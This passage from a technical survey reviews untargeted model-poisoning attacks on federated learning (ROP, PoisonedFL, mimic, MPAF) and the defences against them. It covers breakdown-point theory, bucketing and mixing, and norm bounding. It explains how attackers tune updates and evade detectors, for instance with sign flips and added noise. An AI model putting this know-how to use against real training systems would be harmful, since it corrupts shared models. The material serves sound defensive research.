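Centred clipping has a weakness that ALIE does not exploit. ALIE attackers start from the current honest mean, but the server measures distance from the previous combined step. The gap between these two points uses up part of the permitted distance τ, so clipping shrinks the attackers' shift. An attacker who starts from the server's reference point can use all of τ for the shift. The attacker can easily calculate this reference by dividing the difference between the last two global models by the step size.

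Özfatura and colleagues built the relocated orthogonal perturbation (ROP) attack on this idea. Attackers take a fixed vector, remove the part parallel to the recent direction of training, scale the rest to a chosen length and add it to the reference. The resulting push is almost perpendicular to the direction of training and changes little from round to round. Momentum makes the reference steadier, which helps the attackers keep pushing in the same direction.

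Checking the angle between an update and the reference would not expose this attack, because the attackers' updates were, on average, better aligned with the reference than honest updates were. With β = 0.9 and τ = 1, the average cosine similarity to the reference was 0.44 for the attackers' updates and 0.07 for honest ones.

The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ROP with centred clipping at τ = 1.

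| Attackers among 25 clients | No momentum | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.4% | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| 2 | 45.1% | 80.0% | 79.6% |
| 3 | 34.4% | 71.6% | 65.9% |
| 5 | 22.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |
| 7 | 22.6% | 34.0% | 45.8% |

Momentum still helps greatly against one or two attackers, but it is not enough to protect the model against five. With five attackers, the trimmed mean, which has no reference point, did better than centred clipping, reaching 65.9 percent at β = 0.99. In these tests, ROP used its default settings, which place the shift around the reference point of centred clipping.

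The choice of τ also matters more than Karimireddy and colleagues had suggested. Özfatura and colleagues found that when clients had different data, centred clipping with τ = 0.1 and strong momentum could fail to train a model even without attackers.

To make the reference harder to predict, they proposed sequential centred clipping:

1. The server sorts clients by the cosine similarity between their updates and the previous combined step, and divides them into bands, three in the experiments.
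2. It forms small groups by drawing one client at random from each band.
3. It averages the first group and clips the result around the previous combined step.
4. The clipped result becomes the reference for the next group, and so on until the last group.

ROP attackers send similar updates, so they tend to fall into the same band, and step 2 then spreads them over different groups. They also cannot know which reference the server will use for them. ALIE attackers may fall into several bands, so some groups can contain more than one attacker. Özfatura and colleagues therefore recommend combining the method with momentum at β = 0.9, and they report near-normal accuracy on CIFAR-10 with this setting.

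They tested the repair with the same attacks as before, not with one designed to defeat it. The published procedure may also have a weakness. If a group's average is within τ of the current reference, it replaces that reference, so with a large τ the final result would be the average of only the last group's three clients.

### PoisonedFL

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, argue that many earlier attacks fail because their changes in later rounds reverse those from earlier rounds. They measured the flipping rate, the fraction of parameters that an attacker pushes in the opposite direction from the round before. Under directed deviation on MNIST with the trimmed mean, the rate was about 10 percent for nearly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. Later the rate rose above 40 percent and the model recovered.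 This rise is expected because the attack pushes against the honest updates, which change direction more often as the model approaches an optimum.

In the PoisonedFL attack, the attacker picks a random sign for each parameter at the start and never changes it. The resulting direction is unrelated to the gradient, but moving a network far enough in almost any random direction ruins its accuracy. The attacker uses fake clients that have no real data and need only the global models that the server sends out.

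In each round, the attackers use the server's last step to estimate the relative sizes of the honest changes, so that their update resembles an honest one. They then scale it to a multiple of that step's length, starting at 8. To find out whether the server is filtering them out, they count how many parameters have moved in the chosen direction over the last 50 rounds. If the count is no higher than chance would explain, they reduce the multiple by 30 percent, though never below 0.5. In a model with a million parameters, it is enough for 50.12 percent of them to have moved in the chosen direction for the attackers to count the attack as a success.

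Under plain averaging, this scaling produces runaway growth. The experiments used 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, so δ was about 17 percent. At a multiple of 8, the attackers' contribution alone makes each step about a third longer than the last. Robust rules prevent this growth but still let through part of the attackers' push in every round.

The table shows the error rate on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 90 percent. The server selected 10 percent of clients per round. FLCert trains separate models on ten groups of clients and takes a majority vote. FLDetector removes suspicious clients before training.

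| Defence | No attack | ALIE | Min-max | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 34.2% | 34.9% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 34.8% | 34.6% | 44.8% | 90.0% |
| Median | 34.5% | 34.3% | 54.6% | 90.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 34.7% | 35.2% | 49.0% | 90.0% |
| Norm bounding | 35.0% | 36.0% | 62.9% | 90.0% |
| FLTrust | 34.8% | 34.2% | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| FLAME | 37.5% | 35.4% | 37.3% | 80.1% |
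| FLCert | 37.9% | 40.0% | 37.7% | 90.0% |
| FLDetector | 34.5% | 37.8% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Fake clients numbering 5 percent of the genuine ones were enough to defeat every defence in the table except Multi-Krum and FLAME. The attack did less well on the Purchase data set, where the error rate with FLAME rose only from 12.3 to 28.1 percent. With the trimmed mean on the same data, directed deviation raised the error rate to 70.0 percent, compared with 53.9 percent for PoisonedFL.

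The defences failed partly because they filtered out only some of the malicious updates. On Purchase, about 32 percent passed Multi-Krum and 44 percent passed FLAME. Low curvature may be another reason. In the theorem by Karimireddy and colleagues, the floor is inversely proportional to the curvature, and a large network probably has many directions in which the loss is nearly flat, so even a small bias can move the model far.

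Özfatura and colleagues showed that ALIE's shift hardly changes direction between rounds, so self-cancellation doesn't explain why the attack did so little harm in these tests. Xie, Fang and Gong used z = 0.74, and the shift may have been too small for this training setup. Consistency seems necessary for a small bias to do serious harm, but it is not sufficient.

### Scoring clients by their history

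A server can also use its memory to identify and remove attackers. In the example at the start of this section, each attacker's update is 0.5σ above the honest mean. If the server averages 36 updates from the same client, the noise in that average falls to σ/6, so the shift is three times the noise.

FLDetector instead treats a client as suspicious if its updates are inconsistent from one round to the next. In the tests by Xie, Fang and Gong, it observed all clients for 300 rounds, then removed the suspects and trained a new model with the median. It worked well against directed deviation, and the error rate on CIFAR-10 stayed at the normal 34.5 percent. But PoisonedFL's fake clients send unusually consistent updates, so FLDetector classified all of them as honest.

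Detection can increase the error rate. Under the min-max attack, the error rate on CIFAR-10 was 54.6 percent with the median alone and 90.0 percent when FLDetector removed clients first. If FLDetector had found no suspects, the two results should have been about the same. It probably removed honest clients, which left the attackers as a larger share of the remaining clients.

Xie, Fang and Gong also designed detectors against PoisonedFL. One counts how often the signs in each client's updates change between rounds and removes the group of clients with unusually few changes. It identified the fake clients accurately until the attackers flipped a random fraction of their signs. Once this fraction exceeded about 8 percent, the detector found none of the fake clients, and the attack still reduced the model to guessing. The flips barely weakened the attack because the attackers made the flipped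 entries extremely small. A detector that weighted each sign by the size of its entry would be harder to evade with such flips.

All PoisonedFL clients send the same vector, so another detector looks for clients whose updates stay unusually close to one another over 20 rounds. The attackers evaded it by adding different random noise to each copy. The noise had to be slightly larger than the update, but the error rate still reached about 90 percent because the noise changed only the sizes of the entries and the attackers kept pushing in a consistent direction.

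Attackers who can create new identities can avoid detection more simply by replacing their clients. In the example with a shift of 0.5σ, a client that leaves after 10 contributions never gets beyond about 1.6 standard deviations, which is common among honest clients. Its replacement starts with a clean record. If the server selects 10 percent of clients per round, collecting 36 updates from one client takes about 360 rounds, which gives the attackers plenty of time to replace it.

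The server could give newcomers little weight until they have built up a record, but it would then mostly ignore honest devices that take part only a few times. The method in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* either bans suspected devices permanently or clears its list of suspects at regular intervals. Karimireddy and colleagues consider a permanent ban risky and point out that the alternative depends heavily on the chosen settings.

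Records are most useful when a few verified institutions take part in every round. A hospital or bank cannot easily return under a new name, and the server soon has enough updates from each one to separate a small bias from noise. Xie, Fang and Gong acknowledge that PoisonedFL, like other model poisoning attacks, is harder to carry out in such a system.

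## How differences between honest clients lower the tolerable share of attackers

A long record can show that one hospital's updates always differ from everyone else's, but not whether the hospital is hostile or treats unusual patients. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, point out that the server should ignore updates from a hostile hospital, but that updates from one with unusual patients are a valuable source of specialised data.

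A robust rule can return an inaccurate result even when it removes the attacker. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for testing attacks and defences, gives an example with three honest clients who send 1, 4 and 7 in one coordinate. An attacker sends −4, the negative of the honest mean. The trimmed mean discards −4 but also the honest 7, and returns 2.5 instead of 4. If all three honest clients had sent 4, the result would have been 4.

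### One set of messages, two sets of honest clients

Suppose ten clients train a single parameter w, and the server knows that two of them are hostile but not which two. In every round, clients 1 and 2 send w − 5 and the other eight send w. While w is between 0 and 5, the two groups push in opposite directions. Two explanations fit these messages:

- Clients 1 and 2 are attackers. The eight honest clients all have the loss w²/2, so the best model is w = 0.
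- Clients 9 and 10 are attackers who imitate the majority. Clients 1 and 2 are honest but have unusual data, with the loss (w − 5)²/2. The average honest gradient is w − 1.25, so the best model is w = 1.25.

Any answer is at least 0.625 away from one of these two optima, so its excess loss is at least 0.195 under one of the explanations. Keeping records does not help, because each client sends the same messages in both cases, and client momentum does not help because there is no noise to average out.

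Karimireddy and colleagues turned this argument into a general lower bound on the error, which holds however many gradients the clients compute. They also used the argument to design an attack called mimic, in which every attacker copies the updates of one chosen honest client, so no filter can separate the copies from the original. They tested mimic on MNIST with 25 clients, 5 of them hostile, and divided the images by digit to give clients very different data. Accuracy was 37.3 percent with Krum and 64.3 percent with the median, compared with 92.7 percent with the plain mean. When the clients had similar data, all the rules stayed above 90 percent.

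### Measuring the differences

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe heterogeneity with two numbers, G and B. Honest clients satisfy (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity if, at every model w,

(average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² over the honest clients) ≤ G² + B²‖ḡ‖²

Here gᵢ is the exact gradient of client i's loss and ḡ is the mean of the honest clients' gradients. G limits the differences that remain at the optimum, where ḡ is zero, and B limits how fast they grow as the model moves away from it. In the ten-client example, if clients 1 and 2 are honest, the differences are the same at every w, so B = 0 and G² = 4.69.

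Earlier theory used G alone, but Allouah and colleagues show that this fails even for simple least-squares regression. Suppose one client has the loss w²/2 and another has a constant loss. Their gradients are w and 0, and each differs from the mean by |w|/2. The average squared difference, w²/4, grows without limit as |w| grows, so no fixed G can bound it, but the bound with G = 0 and B = 1 matches it exactly.

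B mostly reflects differences in curvature. If every honest client's loss is convex, the condition holds with B² = 2Lₘₐₓ/μ − 1, where Lₘₐₓ is the largest curvature of any honest client's loss and μ is the smallest curvature of their average loss. This estimate is cautious, giving B² = 3 for the two clients above when the true value is 1. Gaucher and colleagues derive an alternative, B² = 2Δ²/μ², where Δ is the largest difference in curvature between two honest clients. Clients whose losses have the same shape but different optima therefore have B = 0, and G captures all of their disagreement.

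### The breakdown point

Allouah and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error once the attacker share reaches

1/(2 + B²)

This is the breakdown point. Below it, any algorithm can still end up with an excess loss of at least

(1/8μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

for f attackers among n clients. The theorem assumes that the average honest loss is strongly convex and that G is above zero.

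Adding a third client to the two-client example shows where the breakdown point comes from. Client 1 sends w − z, client 2 always sends 0, and client 3 sends w. If client 3 is the attacker, the best model is z, and if client 1 is the attacker, the best model is 0. The server receives the same gradients in both cases, so it can't tell which model is right. The two honest clients satisfy the condition with G = 0 and B = 1 in either case, however large z is, so the server's error can be arbitrarily large. One attacker among three clients is therefore too many, which agrees with the formula for B = 1.

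Client 2 is honest, but its loss does not depend on w. That leaves one attacker and only one honest client whose loss does depend on w. Larger groups have the same balance if n − 2f honest clients have flat losses, because this leaves f other honest clients and f attackers. The average squared difference between the honest clients' gradients and their mean is then (n − 2f)/f times the squared mean gradient. The condition allows this when B² is at least (n − 2f)/f, or equivalently when the attacker share is at least 1/(2 + B²). In the published proof, the flat losses have a slight curvature that shrinks as z grows.

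The table gives the breakdown point and the smallest excess loss that any algorithm can guarantee, in units of G²/μ, for 100 clients.

| B | Breakdown point | 10 attackers | 30 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.016 | 0.094 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.018 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 0.031 | No guarantee |

Raising B from 0 to 1 barely changes the error with 10 attackers but quadruples it with 30, because 30 percent is close to the breakdown point of one third. For the ten-client example, the formula gives 0.195, the same as the direct calculation.

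*Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes one of the special cases in which attackers cannot go unnoticed. If G is zero and each honest client's loss has only one stationary point, all honest clients have the same best model, and an attacker who deviates stands out whatever the value of B. The three-client example is different because client 2 has no single best model.

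Karimireddy and colleagues argue that G is typically zero for networks large enough to fit every client's data at once. They prove that training can then reach the optimum despite attackers if B² is below 1/(60cδ), where c is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. With c = 1 and 10 percent attackers, B² would have to be below about 0.17. This limit is far stricter than the one implied by the breakdown point, which falls to 10 percent when B² reaches 8.

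Allouah and colleagues also looked for a breakdown point in practice. They trained a simple classifier on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit, and one to nine sign-flipping attackers. They tried Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, each after a mixing step explained below. All four failed when there were four or more attackers, which is more than a quarter of the clients. A breakdown point of one quarter would correspond to B² = 2. The experiment supports the idea that the limit can be well below one half, but it doesn't show exactly where the limit is, because a different algorithm might have survived.

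### When the combined step still points downhill

The lower bound applies to every algorithm. What a particular aggregation rule can guarantee depends on the coefficient called ν in the section on the median and Krum. *Fixing by Mixing*, which introduced this coefficient, writes it as κ and calls a rule (f, κ)-robust if its combined step a satisfies

‖a − ḡ‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² over the honest clients)

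for any updates and any choice of n − f honest clients. In the example with 1, 4 and 7, the squared error is 2.25 and the average squared difference is 6, a ratio of 0.375. The rule's κ has to cover the worst such ratio over all possible updates.

Combining this definition with gradient dissimilarity gives

‖a − ḡ‖² ≤ κG² + κB²‖ḡ‖²

As before, attackers cannot reverse the step while its error is shorter than ḡ. This is certain if κB² < 1 and

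‖ḡ‖² > κG²/(1 − κB²)

The limit on ‖a − ḡ‖² also leads to an upper bound on the error of the whole training run. Let F be the average honest loss, L its largest curvature and 1/L the step size. One round then changes F by at most (‖a − ḡ‖² − ‖ḡ‖²)/2L. Inserting the limit on the error and adding up T rounds gives the bound of Allouah and colleagues:

average of ‖ḡ‖² over the rounds ≤ κG²/(1 − κB²) + 2L(F(w₀) − F*)/((1 − κB²)T)

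F(w₀) is the loss at the start and F* is the lowest possible loss. The second term shrinks toward zero with more training, but the first remains as an error floor. For strongly convex losses, the corresponding floor on the excess loss is κG²/(2μ(1 − κB²)).

A rule whose κ reached its minimum possible value, f/(n − 2f), would work up to the breakdown point, with an error floor only four times the lower bound. Allouah and colleagues knew of no such rule. The next table applies the formulas listed by Gaucher and colleagues to 10 attackers among 100 clients. The Huber estimator in the table is closely related to centred clipping.

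| Rule | κ | Guarantee requires B below | Error floor at B = 0, in units of G²/μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best conceivable | 0.125 | 2.8 | 0.06 |
| Huber estimator | 0.29 | 1.9 | 0.14 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.3 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Geometric median | 5.1 | 0.44 | 2.5 |

These are worst-case guarantees, and actual errors can be much smaller. Allouah and colleagues compared a version of their bound with measured losses in a regression task with 20 honest clients. The two followed a similar curve as attackers were added. But when attackers made up more than a quarter of the clients, the bound exceeded the loss before training, so it was not useful.

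Heterogeneity can also slow training. The factor 1 − κB² appears in the rate of convergence as well as in the floor. If κB² is 0.75, the bound allows training to take four times as long. Allouah and colleagues observed some slowing in experiments but left open whether every robust method must be slowed this way.

### Averaging updates before aggregation

The server can reduce the error by making the updates more alike before it applies a robust rule. Bucketing, Karimireddy and colleagues' method, randomly divides the clients into groups of s and averages the updates in each group, and the robust rule then combines these averages. Nearest-neighbour mixing, from *Fixing by Mixing*, instead replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, counting the update itself.

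The five values from the first section (−6, 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3) show the difference:

- Bucketing in pairs might produce the groups (−6, 1.0), (0.7, 1.3) and (1.1), with averages of −2.5, 1.0 and 1.1. The median is 1.0.
- Mixing with f = 1 turns each honest value into 1.025, the honest mean, because −6 is never among its four nearest values. The attacker's value becomes −0.8. The median and Krum both return 1.025.

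Bucketing divides the expected squared distance between honest updates by the group size s, but one attacker contaminates a whole group. In the example, the hostile share rises from one in five clients to one in three groups. With 17 clients, 4 attackers and groups of two, as many as four of the nine groups can be hostile. The random division may also leave the honest averages far apart in a given round.

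Mixing involves no randomness. If the original rule has coefficient κ, the combination has a coefficient of at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

For a rule such as Krum, whose κ stays above a constant however few attackers there are, mixing improves the guarantee when attackers are rare. With one attacker among 100 clients, it lowers the guaranteed coefficient of the geometric median from 4.1 to 0.41. But the formula can improve on κ only if attackers make up less than one ninth of the clients. For larger shares, the evidence for mixing comes from experiments.

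*Fixing by Mixing* tested both methods on MNIST with 17 clients whose data differed greatly, 4 of them hostile. Clients used momentum with β = 0.9, and the attackers tuned the strength of inner product manipulation to do the most harm. Accuracy without attackers was 98.0 percent. The table gives the highest accuracy reached during training, averaged over five runs.

| Rule | Attack | Rule alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
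|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Sign flipping | 51.2% | 47.5% | 82.4% |
| | Inner product manipulation | 10.3% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Median | Sign flipping | 28.0% | 51.0% | 85.1% |
| | Inner product manipulation | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | Sign flipping | 27.5% | 51.0% | 84.8% |
| | Inner product manipulation | 70.0% | 42.8% | 79.9% |
| Geometric median | Sign flipping | 57.9% | 91.3% | 86.3% |
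| | Inner product manipulation | 65.6% | 44.7% | 75.3% |

Mixing did best in every row except sign flipping against the geometric median, even though its formula does not guarantee any improvement at the attacker share used, 24 percent. Bucketing made three of the eight results worse. Its results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 21 points for the median and the trimmed mean under inner product manipulation. Those two rules gave identical results after bucketing, probably because trimming four values from each end of nine leaves only the median. Even with mixing, the model lost at least 18 points under the tuned attack.

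Karimireddy and colleagues had reported better results for bucketing. In their tests with 5 attackers among 25 clients, bucketing in groups of two improved almost every rule under both attacks. Their smaller share of attackers may explain part of the difference, and so may the later study's tuned attack. Bucketing also helped against the mimic attack, raising accuracy from 64.3 to 78.6 percent with the median and from 78.9 to 91.2 percent with the geometric median.

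### Theory from 2026: noise, batch size and speed

The bounds above assume that each client computes its exact gradient. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, extend them to gradients from random batches, whose noise has variance σ². The error floor for the squared gradient then becomes, up to a constant,

κ(G² + σ²)/(1 − κB²)

Client momentum removes σ² from this floor but not G², and it does not improve the rate at which training approaches the floor. Ruan and colleagues also proved matching lower bounds, using an artificial aggregation rule that makes the largest error its κ allows in every round. A proof that relies on κ alone therefore cannot establish lower floors, though a particular rule may do better.

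Ruan and colleagues first ran experiments on MNIST without attackers to separate the two sources of error. When clients had very different data and used batches of 64 images, the robust rules did worse than plain averaging, and momentum made almost no difference. When clients had similar data and used batches of a single image, the rules did much worse than plain averaging without momentum and about as well with it. When the experiments combined different data, single-image batches and 4 sign-flipping attackers among 17 clients, momentum helped but a gap remained.

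*On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) calculates the differences between gradients from the data instead of assuming values for G and B. In linear regression, the term that plays the role of B² shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the number of new examples each client uses per round. Large enough batches therefore satisfy κB² < 1 for any fixed κ, as long as fewer than half of the clients are hostile. Larger batches do not remove the floor, because part of it depends on how far apart the clients' true parameters are.

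This does not contradict the breakdown point, because Toso and colleagues assume that every honest client's input features have the same covariance. All honest losses then have the same curvature, and only sampling error makes B differ from zero. This rules out a client with a flat loss. In the three-client example, more data would not help.

Gaucher and colleagues focus on the number of rounds. They treat the output of a robust rule as an inexact gradient, with a fixed error of κG² and a relative error of κB²‖ḡ‖², so they can use existing results on optimisation with such gradients. The number of rounds is proportional to L/μ for ordinary gradient descent and to √(L/μ) for their accelerated method, which has an error floor of the same order. If L/μ is 100, the accelerated method needs roughly a tenth as many rounds, ignoring constants. However, it requires κB² to be below about 0.1 instead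 of 1, so it tolerates fewer attackers.

A second method requires the server to have an approximation of the honest loss that takes little compute to evaluate, for example from one trusted client. In each round, the server solves a small optimisation problem with this approximation. The number of rounds then depends on Δ/μ instead of L/μ, which greatly reduces communication if clients' losses have similar curvature. In tests on MNIST, both methods needed far fewer rounds than gradient descent. The method with the trusted approximation was about as robust as gradient descent, and the accelerated methods were less robust.

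All these results assume that curvature has a fixed upper limit, which is not true of a loss such as w⁴. At w = 10 its gradient is 4,000, so a step size of 0.01 moves the model to −30 and training diverges without any attacker. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) lets the curvature grow with the gradient, up to L₀ plus L₁ times the gradient's length. The server combines the clients' momentum with a robust rule, then moves the model a set distance in the resulting direction, regardless of the combined vector's length.

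The length of the gradient falls in proportion to K^(−1/4) over K rounds, down to a floor of 4κζ, where ζ bounds the differences between honest gradients, as G does when B = 0. Its square therefore falls at the same rate as in Ruan and colleagues' analysis. The floors are not directly comparable, because Bolatov and colleagues define κ with distances rather than squared distances. In tests with 3 attackers among 20 clients, including sign flipping on MNIST data sorted by digit, the method was more robust than momentum without the fixed step length.

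The new analysis relaxes the assumption about curvature but returns to a fixed limit on heterogeneity. That limit is hard to satisfy for the losses the analysis is meant to cover. For example, two honest clients with losses w⁴ and 2w⁴ have the same best model, but the difference between their gradients grows without bound as w increases.

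## Limits on update size, and the harm that remains in large deployments

Norm bounding is much simpler than the rules and mixing steps in the previous section. The server chooses a limit τ, replaces every update g with

g · min(1, τ/‖g‖)

and takes the plain average. It does not have to sort values, measure distances between clients or guess how many clients are hostile. The cost of Multi-Krum grows with the square of the number of clients in a round, which Shejwalkar and colleagues consider prohibitive because a production round can include up to 5,000.

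### What a length limit leaves

In the five-value example from the first section (−6, 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3), a limit of 1.3 turns −6 into −1.3 and leaves the other values unchanged. The mean rises from −0.38 to 0.56, compared with an honest mean of 1.025. The limit removes the attacker's amplification but doesn't change the direction of the update, and an attacker's update of −1.3 would not have been altered at all.

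To see how much harm this allows, suppose every honest update has length τ. The updates point in somewhat different directions, so their average is shorter. Let its length be ρτ, with ρ between 0 and 1. The attackers all send the same vector of length τ, pointing straight against this average. Measured along the honest average, the combined step is

(1 − δ)ρτ − δτ

which is zero when

δ = ρ/(1 + ρ)

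This is the earlier threshold for plain averaging with λ = 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.2, attackers cancel all progress once they send one sixth of the updates.

The value of ρ depends on how closely the honest clients' updates align. In a large round, ρ² is about equal to the average cosine similarity between two honest updates.

| Average cosine between honest updates | ρ | Attacker share that cancels progress | Progress left with 1% attackers |
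|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 33% | 97% |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 17% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 9% | 89% |
| 0.0025 | 0.05 | 5% | 79% |

The attackers gain this advantage by sending identical vectors, which, unlike honest updates, do not cancel one another. Attackers who each reverse their own update lack this advantage and, if clients have similar data, still need to control half of the clients.

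### Choosing the limit

Honest updates usually get shorter as a model converges, but under a fixed limit τ, attackers can keep sending updates of length τ. If the honest updates average to length m, attackers can cancel them by making up m/(m + τ) of the clients, a share that falls towards zero as m shrinks. On the toy loss w²/2 with 10 percent attackers, the model settles at w = 0.11τ instead of the minimum at w = 0.

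A smaller τ lowers this error floor but slows training, because the server also shortens the honest updates. With η = 0.1 and τ = 1, the model needs about 113 rounds to get from w = 10 to w = 1. With τ = 0.1, the floor is ten times closer to the optimum, but the same distance takes 1,125 rounds.

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, found a similar trade-off on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 clients and 25 selected per round. Without an attack, the highest accuracy in 2,000 rounds was 78.9 percent at τ = 0.5 and 83.7 percent at τ = 2. When attackers controlled 10 percent of the clients, the highest accuracy fell to 41.7 percent at τ = 0.5 and to 10.0 percent, no better than guessing, at τ = 2. In a similar run at τ = 0.5, honest updates fell below the limit after about round 1,500, while the attackers' updates stayed at the limit and so gained influence.

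The server can instead adjust the limit during training. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) sets it to r times the median update length that clients report. Attackers can report false lengths, but as long as they are a minority, they cannot push the median outside the range of honest lengths. With r = 1.5, the limit varied between 0.24 and 0.86 in one image task, so any fixed value would have been far too high or too low for part of the training.

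If honest updates have the median length, the cancelling share under this method is ρ/(r + ρ), or about 12 percent for ρ = 0.2 and r = 1.5. The share no longer falls merely because all honest updates get shorter, but it does fall if they agree less with one another, which is likely near an optimum. Lycklama and colleagues tested the method mainly against backdoors, so their results do not show how well it limits untargeted harm.

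### How often a round contains an attacker

In cross-device training, the server's random choice of clients gives some further protection. If a fraction p of all clients are attackers and the server selects n clients, the probability of selecting at least one attacker is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The last column below assumes norm bounding, ρ = 0.2 and attackers who know the honest average.

| Hostile share of all clients | Rounds of 50 with an attacker | Rounds of 5,000 with an attacker | Average progress lost |
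|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 39% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 99% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 40% | Nearly all | 6% |

Under plain averaging, a single attacker can ruin the model in one round, so the middle columns matter most. Rounds with few clients delay the damage, but with 5,000 clients per round, an attacker would probably appear within the first two rounds even if only 0.01 percent of clients were hostile. Round size matters much less with norm bounding. One attacker among 50 clients shortens that round's step by 12 percent, compared with 0.12 percent for one among 5,000.

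At ρ = 0.2, reversing the step in a round of 50 clients takes at least nine attackers. If 1 percent of all clients are hostile, about two rounds in a billion include that many. If 10 percent are hostile, about 6 percent of rounds do.

Cross-silo systems lack this protection because every client takes part in every round. One hostile hospital among ten would cut progress to 40 percent of normal at ρ = 0.2 and slightly reverse training at ρ = 0.1.

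### Tests with small shares of attackers

The study by Shejwalkar and colleagues is the main test of untargeted attacks under conditions meant to resemble production. It used far more clients than most earlier work and selected only a few of them per round. To get 34,000 clients for FEMNIST, the researchers split the handwriting of each of 3,400 people into ten parts. The next table gives accuracies from the paper's introduction for plain averaging when 0.01 percent of clients carry out model poisoning. The expected number of attacked rounds is a calculation, not a figure from the paper.

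| Dataset | Clients | Selected per round | Rounds | Expected rounds with an attacker | Accuracy, before and after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 500 | 2.5 | 83.4% → 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 86.6% → 82.9% |
| Purchase-100 | 5,000 | 25 | 500 | 1.2 | 85.4% → 76.4% |

The paper's results section gives a different figure for FEMNIST, a loss of about 2 points from 82.3 percent, where the introduction gives 10 points from 83.4. The figures for data poisoning by 0.1 percent of clients also differ, at 2 points in the introduction and about 5 in the results. The results section defines the loss as the drop in the highest accuracy reached in any round. The introduction does not define it, but its 10-point loss is probably not a drop in final accuracy. The attackers' updates were so long that, according to the paper, selecting even one of them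 prevents any further learning. About nine in ten FEMNIST runs would select at least one and so end with accuracy close to guessing.

Using the highest accuracy makes plain averaging look safer than it is. In half of the FEMNIST runs, the first attacker would appear only after about 140 rounds, when the model may already be close to its best. The highest accuracy then comes from before the attack and does not reflect the collapse. To recover the good model, an operator would have to save earlier versions and test each one rather than simply deploy the last. In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) make the related argument that robustness concerns the worst case, and that a compromised client selected near the end of training can do great damage even if such a selection is unlikely.

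The two smaller datasets have 5,000 and 1,000 clients. A share of 0.01 percent would be half a client in the first and a tenth of a client in the second, so the results at that share cannot come from a fixed group of compromised clients.

The evidence for norm bounding is stronger. With realistic shares of attackers, none of the attacks lowered accuracy by more than one point under norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. When there was no attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.6 percent with or without norm bounding. Mozaffari and colleagues' tighter limit lowered accuracy more, so the loss depends on τ.

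Shejwalkar and colleagues also looked for slow damage by training for 5,000 rounds with 0.1 percent attackers, ten times the share they consider realistic for model poisoning. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, while norm bounding lost less than 5 points. This fits how the rules work, since Multi-Krum can discard a whole update, but norm bounding always lets a shortened version through, and a fixed limit gives that version more weight late in training.

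The more complex rules were not always better when attackers were common. With 10 percent attackers, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than norm bounding on FEMNIST and about the same on CIFAR-10.

### Compromised phones and fake clients

These results are reassuring only if attackers cannot control a large share of clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that controlling that many would be too expensive. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and break into their operating systems, rent access to devices that are already infected, or compromise a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade anti-malware checks and pay engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. The same engineers could instead earn money from stolen passwords, advertising fraud or ransomware.

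For an app with a billion installations, 25 percent of clients would be 250 million phones, which would cost more than $6 billion at that price. Even 0.01 percent would be 100,000 phones and cost $2.5 million. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that an insider who could use the app itself to control 10 percent or more of clients could probably control the server too, and would not need to poison updates.

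Mouri and colleagues consider large shares of malicious clients more plausible, because malware or a compromised software update can infect many devices at once, and such silent attacks have happened.

Cao and Gong avoid the cost of breaking into phones by creating fake clients. One computer can run many emulated Android phones, over which the attacker has full control. As in PoisonedFL, the fake clients need only the models that the server sends them. In the MPAF attack, they choose a random, untrained model w′ and send

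g = λ(w − w′)

in every round, where w is the current model. Subtracting this update moves the model towards w′. Cao and Gong set λ to a million, which under plain averaging would carry the model far past w′. With 1,000 genuine clients, 10 fake ones and the step size of 0.01 used for the image data, each round would multiply the distance from w′ by about 98, so the model would diverge instead of turning into w′.

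In the experiments, ten fake clients were enough to reduce the accuracy of plain averaging to the level of guessing. With 100 fake clients, MPAF lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy on Purchase-100 by 32 points. Two simpler attacks, sending random noise and reversing the server's previous step, lowered it by at most 4 points. MPAF always pulls towards the same model, whereas Cao and Gong suspect that the simpler attacks partly cancel themselves out over time. PoisonedFL later addressed this problem by using a fixed direction. The server selected all clients in every round by default, but selecting as few as 1 percent made little difference to MPAF because the expected share of attackers stayed the same.

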